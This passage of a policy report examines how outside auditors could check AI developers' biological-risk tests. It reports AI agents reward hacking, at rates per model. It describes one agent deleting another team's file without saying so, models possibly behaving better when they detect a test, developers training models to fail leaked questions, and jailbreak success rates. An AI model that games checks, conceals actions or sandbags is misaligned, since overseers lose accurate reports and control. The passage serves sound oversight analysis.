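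Chiodo's proposal is better suited to checking whether test results carry over to ordinary use. An auditor could send the same borderline requests from an official account and an ordinary one, then compare the answers. If the model helps with about 20 percent of them, 250 requests from each account would give a margin of error of 7 percentage points on the difference, roughly the size of the shift for Askell. Detecting smaller differences would take many more requests. A margin of 1.5 points would require about 5,500 from each account.

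Neither approach fully solves the problem, because a model might recognise the requests themselves as a test, no matter who sends them. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Steinhardt said.

### What attackers add

An adversarial auditor would ignore the developer's own test and try to get help with a biological weapon by any available route. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark of this kind. Testers use jailbreaks, which are messages written to get around a model's safeguards, and measure how often a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, 2.9 percent of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

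An attacker can try repeatedly, which makes success more likely than these rates. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 25 percent chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 47 percent chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, but Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

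Gray Swan also holds public contests in which anyone can win prize money by breaking the models, so contestants have no reason to go easy on the developers. In a contest in late November, attackers succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4 percent against the least resistant.

These results are about safeguards, but the rating item is about capability. A rating needs to measure both, because a jailbroken model that knows little biology may give useless advice, while a very capable model with strong safeguards becomes dangerous if someone steals it and removes the safeguards.

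### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's most widely reported results concern cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job, for instance by tampering with the scorer. Testers put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. One agent was supposed to free up storage shared by several teams. Faisal reports that it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone.

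| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Close rankings are less certain, since the margin of error puts the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A low cheating rate is also ambiguous if the model can detect a test. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but OpenAI's system card describes it as showing more evaluation awareness. It may be unusually honest, or it may behave better when it detects signs of a test, and these scores can't distinguish between the two.

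Cheating can also spoil a capability test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to solve a hard task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. In the biology test, this would make a model look more dangerous than it is. It would also give the developer an excuse to dismiss an alarming score. Checking that excuse means reading records of what the model did, which adds to the cost of the audit.

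Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the companies it rates because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, much as Trustwave hoped to sell security services to its audit clients. The company says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control of the results (InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)), and Faisal adds that it has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Gray Swan is also developing 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own models it rates. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, as an Nvidia model did worst on the tracker's test of hidden malicious instructions, giving way within 15 attacks 94.3 percent of the time. But outsiders can't easily repeat the benchmarks to check for bias, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

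### Who may hold the questions

Gray Swan has a good reason for this secrecy: it keeps the items out of developers' training data. Public benchmarks quickly stop being useful. A biological test has a further reason for secrecy, since the questions and model answers may help someone build a weapon.

Keeping a test private is hard because a tester normally has to send the questions to a model on the developer's own computers, where the developer could record them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that developers promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also add distinctive strings of text to the questions and later check whether a model has memorised those strings.

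A stronger protection is a sealed computing environment in which the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't see the questions. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but so far only with small systems that no customer uses.

The developer is the worst choice to keep the questions, although it may employ some of the people best able to write them. An auditor is more independent, but its staff may later take a job at the company they tested and might bring the questions with them, as KPMG's hires from its own regulator did with confidential information. A government institute can vet its staff and has no clients to lose, though it may struggle to match developers' salaries.

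Several organisations could instead each hold part of the test, which would also help to reveal a leak. A model that has seen the questions in an ordinary benchmark scores suspiciously high. But the developer wants a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, so it might train the model to fail the leaked questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

Suppose 200 questions are split at random among four organisations, 50 to each. The model gets 40 percent right on three of the sets and 15 percent on the fourth. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the fourth set has probably leaked. An auditor who looked only for suspiciously high scores would miss the leak.

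Biologists also have to keep writing and checking new questions. Even then, rotating the questions fixes only part of the item, because new questions don't help if the developer tests an early version of the model or sets no threshold.

### Four levels of assurance

To catch those shortcuts, an assessor has to look at how the company made its decision. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. They describe four ways this happens, each of which could undermine the biology item:

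- The auditor tests the flagship model, but the company also runs a less protected version for a particular customer.
- The company changes the settings after the test, for instance by giving the model a search tool.
- The model refuses a dangerous request in one conversation, but a user gets the same help by splitting it across several.
- The public product is secure, but thieves copy the model from a poorly guarded research system and use it without its safeguards.

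Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) state how much confidence an audit supports. The third column applies each level to the biology item.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, with use of several versions of one system and some internal information | Our own tests found no serious biological help from this system | Abilities that take great skill to draw out, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
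| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, test records and staff interviews | We reproduced a sample of the company's tests, and it followed its release rule | Problems in places the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to every model | No major model went untested | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | The company complied, even if it was trying to deceive us | Completely new methods of evasion |

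An AAL-1 audit would already prevent several of the shortcuts, because the auditor runs private tests, can switch off some of the safeguards and has access to several versions of the model. The auditor doesn't confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, or check how the company decided to release it, until AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues very tentatively estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. For companies that spend billions on computing power, money is probably a smaller obstacle than letting outsiders see their secrets. Technology is an obstacle too. In January 2026, the researchers expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

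"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. That assumption may be reasonable for a company with sloppy habits, but it is risky for one that stands to lose a profitable launch.

The assurance levels could also become boxes to tick. They describe the quality of the audit rather than the safety of the company, so an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's biological safeguards are very poor. A rating that awarded points for having an AAL-2 audit would still reward that company. Raters should publish the level and the finding separately.

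### Rules against gaming the audit

Brundage and colleagues list protection from gaming among the requirements for a rigorous audit. Auditors should choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and should be free to widen the audit if they find something worrying. They should also register their questions and success criteria before seeing any results. In the biology test, registering the criteria first would stop a company from seeing that the model had solved 15 of 40 tasks and then deciding that 15 was acceptable.

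If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should record the company's objections so that an overseer can see what changed. The audit's conclusions should lapse when something important changes, such as the model's access to tools. This rule would handle changes made after a test better than an annual certificate would, provided someone detects them. There is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

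Pre-registration can conflict with an auditor's freedom to follow up surprises. An auditor could do both by reporting the registered test as planned and labelling anything found later as exploratory. Readers would then know which results the auditor could not have tailored to the data.

### Who checks and pays the auditors

An overseer could check whether auditors follow these rules. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, America's audit regulator. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. For the biology item, it could repeat some of the tests from a finished audit.

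KPMG obtained the board's inspection lists, and the board's early rules encouraged checklists. An overseer for AI would therefore need to keep its choice of samples secret, and to repeat tests as well as inspect paperwork.

Payment is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but they accept that this isn't enough if the auditor hopes for repeat business. They would restrict consulting for audit clients and require a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, and they wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026.

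Other professions limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. If all clients pay the same fee, an auditor needs at least seven to stay under 15 percent. The nine companies in the AI Safety Index could support only one such auditor, if each company hired one auditor and the auditor did no other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also serve smaller AI companies.

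Several other arrangements are possible, each with its own weakness:

- Developers could pay into a common pool that assigns auditors, as in the Gujarat trial. This removes the company's choice, but random assignment achieves less if only two or three firms are qualified.
- Insurers could pay, since they lose money when a model causes harm. But a biological catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could cover, so the insurer would not bear the whole loss.
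- Governments could pay. The auditor would then have no corporate client to please, but its budget would depend on politics.

A pool seems the most promising of the three, because it worked in Gujarat, if only as part of a package.

Some of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would gain from greater demand for audits, though several of the paper's proposals would also restrict how much they could earn and from whom.

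### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to make an industry-wide slowdown verifiable. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER act, a bipartisan House proposal that would make embedded evaluators compulsory (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

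An embedded evaluator could learn things about the biology test that no final report would mention. She could ask the engineer who chose the questions why he had dropped some of them, or notice that the launch date was fixed before testing began. Chiodo agrees that auditors mainly need access to people, and says that a million documents are as useless to them as none. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case would probably have benefited from that access.

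But daily contact may make evaluators less willing to criticise. Chiodo told Krywko that people who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Neither gives a measurement of the effect. A company could reduce the risk by replacing evaluators regularly, and an overseer could send people with no ties to the company to repeat some of the evaluators' work. Short postings have a drawback, though, because each newcomer needs time to learn how the company works.

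Redaction is another point of dispute. Amodei would let Anthropic remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks the effort fails from the start if a company reserves any such right. Edwards expects politics and commerce to determine what companies redact.

In the biology item, unfavourable findings are hard to separate from security-sensitive ones, because "The model explained how to make a pathogen more contagious" would be both. The company could legitimately remove the method, but readers still need to know that the test found serious danger. One solution is to agree in advance on a short verdict that the company can't redact, such as whether the model passed the registered threshold. Someone outside the company should also see the full report, as the oversight body would at AAL-3.

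Evaluators with the right skills are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. The biology test alone might require biologists, people skilled at drawing out a model's abilities, statisticians and security engineers. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake from leading an audit but would let recent employees contribute to narrow technical parts of it, which widens the pool but makes the audit somewhat less independent.

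### An industry standards body

The few available experts could assess more AI companies if the whole industry shared them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees brokerages in the United States. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

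A shared body could give every developer the same biological test, keep control of the questions, and assign testers rather than let companies choose them. The results would be easier to compare than those of separately negotiated audits. But every developer would have the same test to optimize for, and a mistake in it would affect all the ratings. If the companies fund and govern the body, it might also hesitate to set a test that several of them would fail. The nuclear industry's own inspectors were backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

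Elon Musk has suggested that companies, including leading Chinese developers, test one another's models (Rubio-Licht). Rivals have the skills and a strong motive to find faults. They also have reasons to exaggerate faults, use the tests to learn secrets, or go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. A neutral body could deal with false alarms by repeating any test that a rival says a model failed.

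Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, says outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants failed checks to be reported to the people who need to know, and she wants companies to be required to fix what testers find. Otherwise, she warns, the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise."

The biology item has this weakness because a developer meets it by testing before release, even if the test finds serious danger and the developer releases the model anyway. The rating organisation could also require that a model over the threshold stay unreleased until the developer has fixed the problem and an outsider has repeated the test. This would give the result consequences, but it would also make a false pass much more valuable to the developer, which increases the need for an auditor whom the developer neither chooses nor pays.
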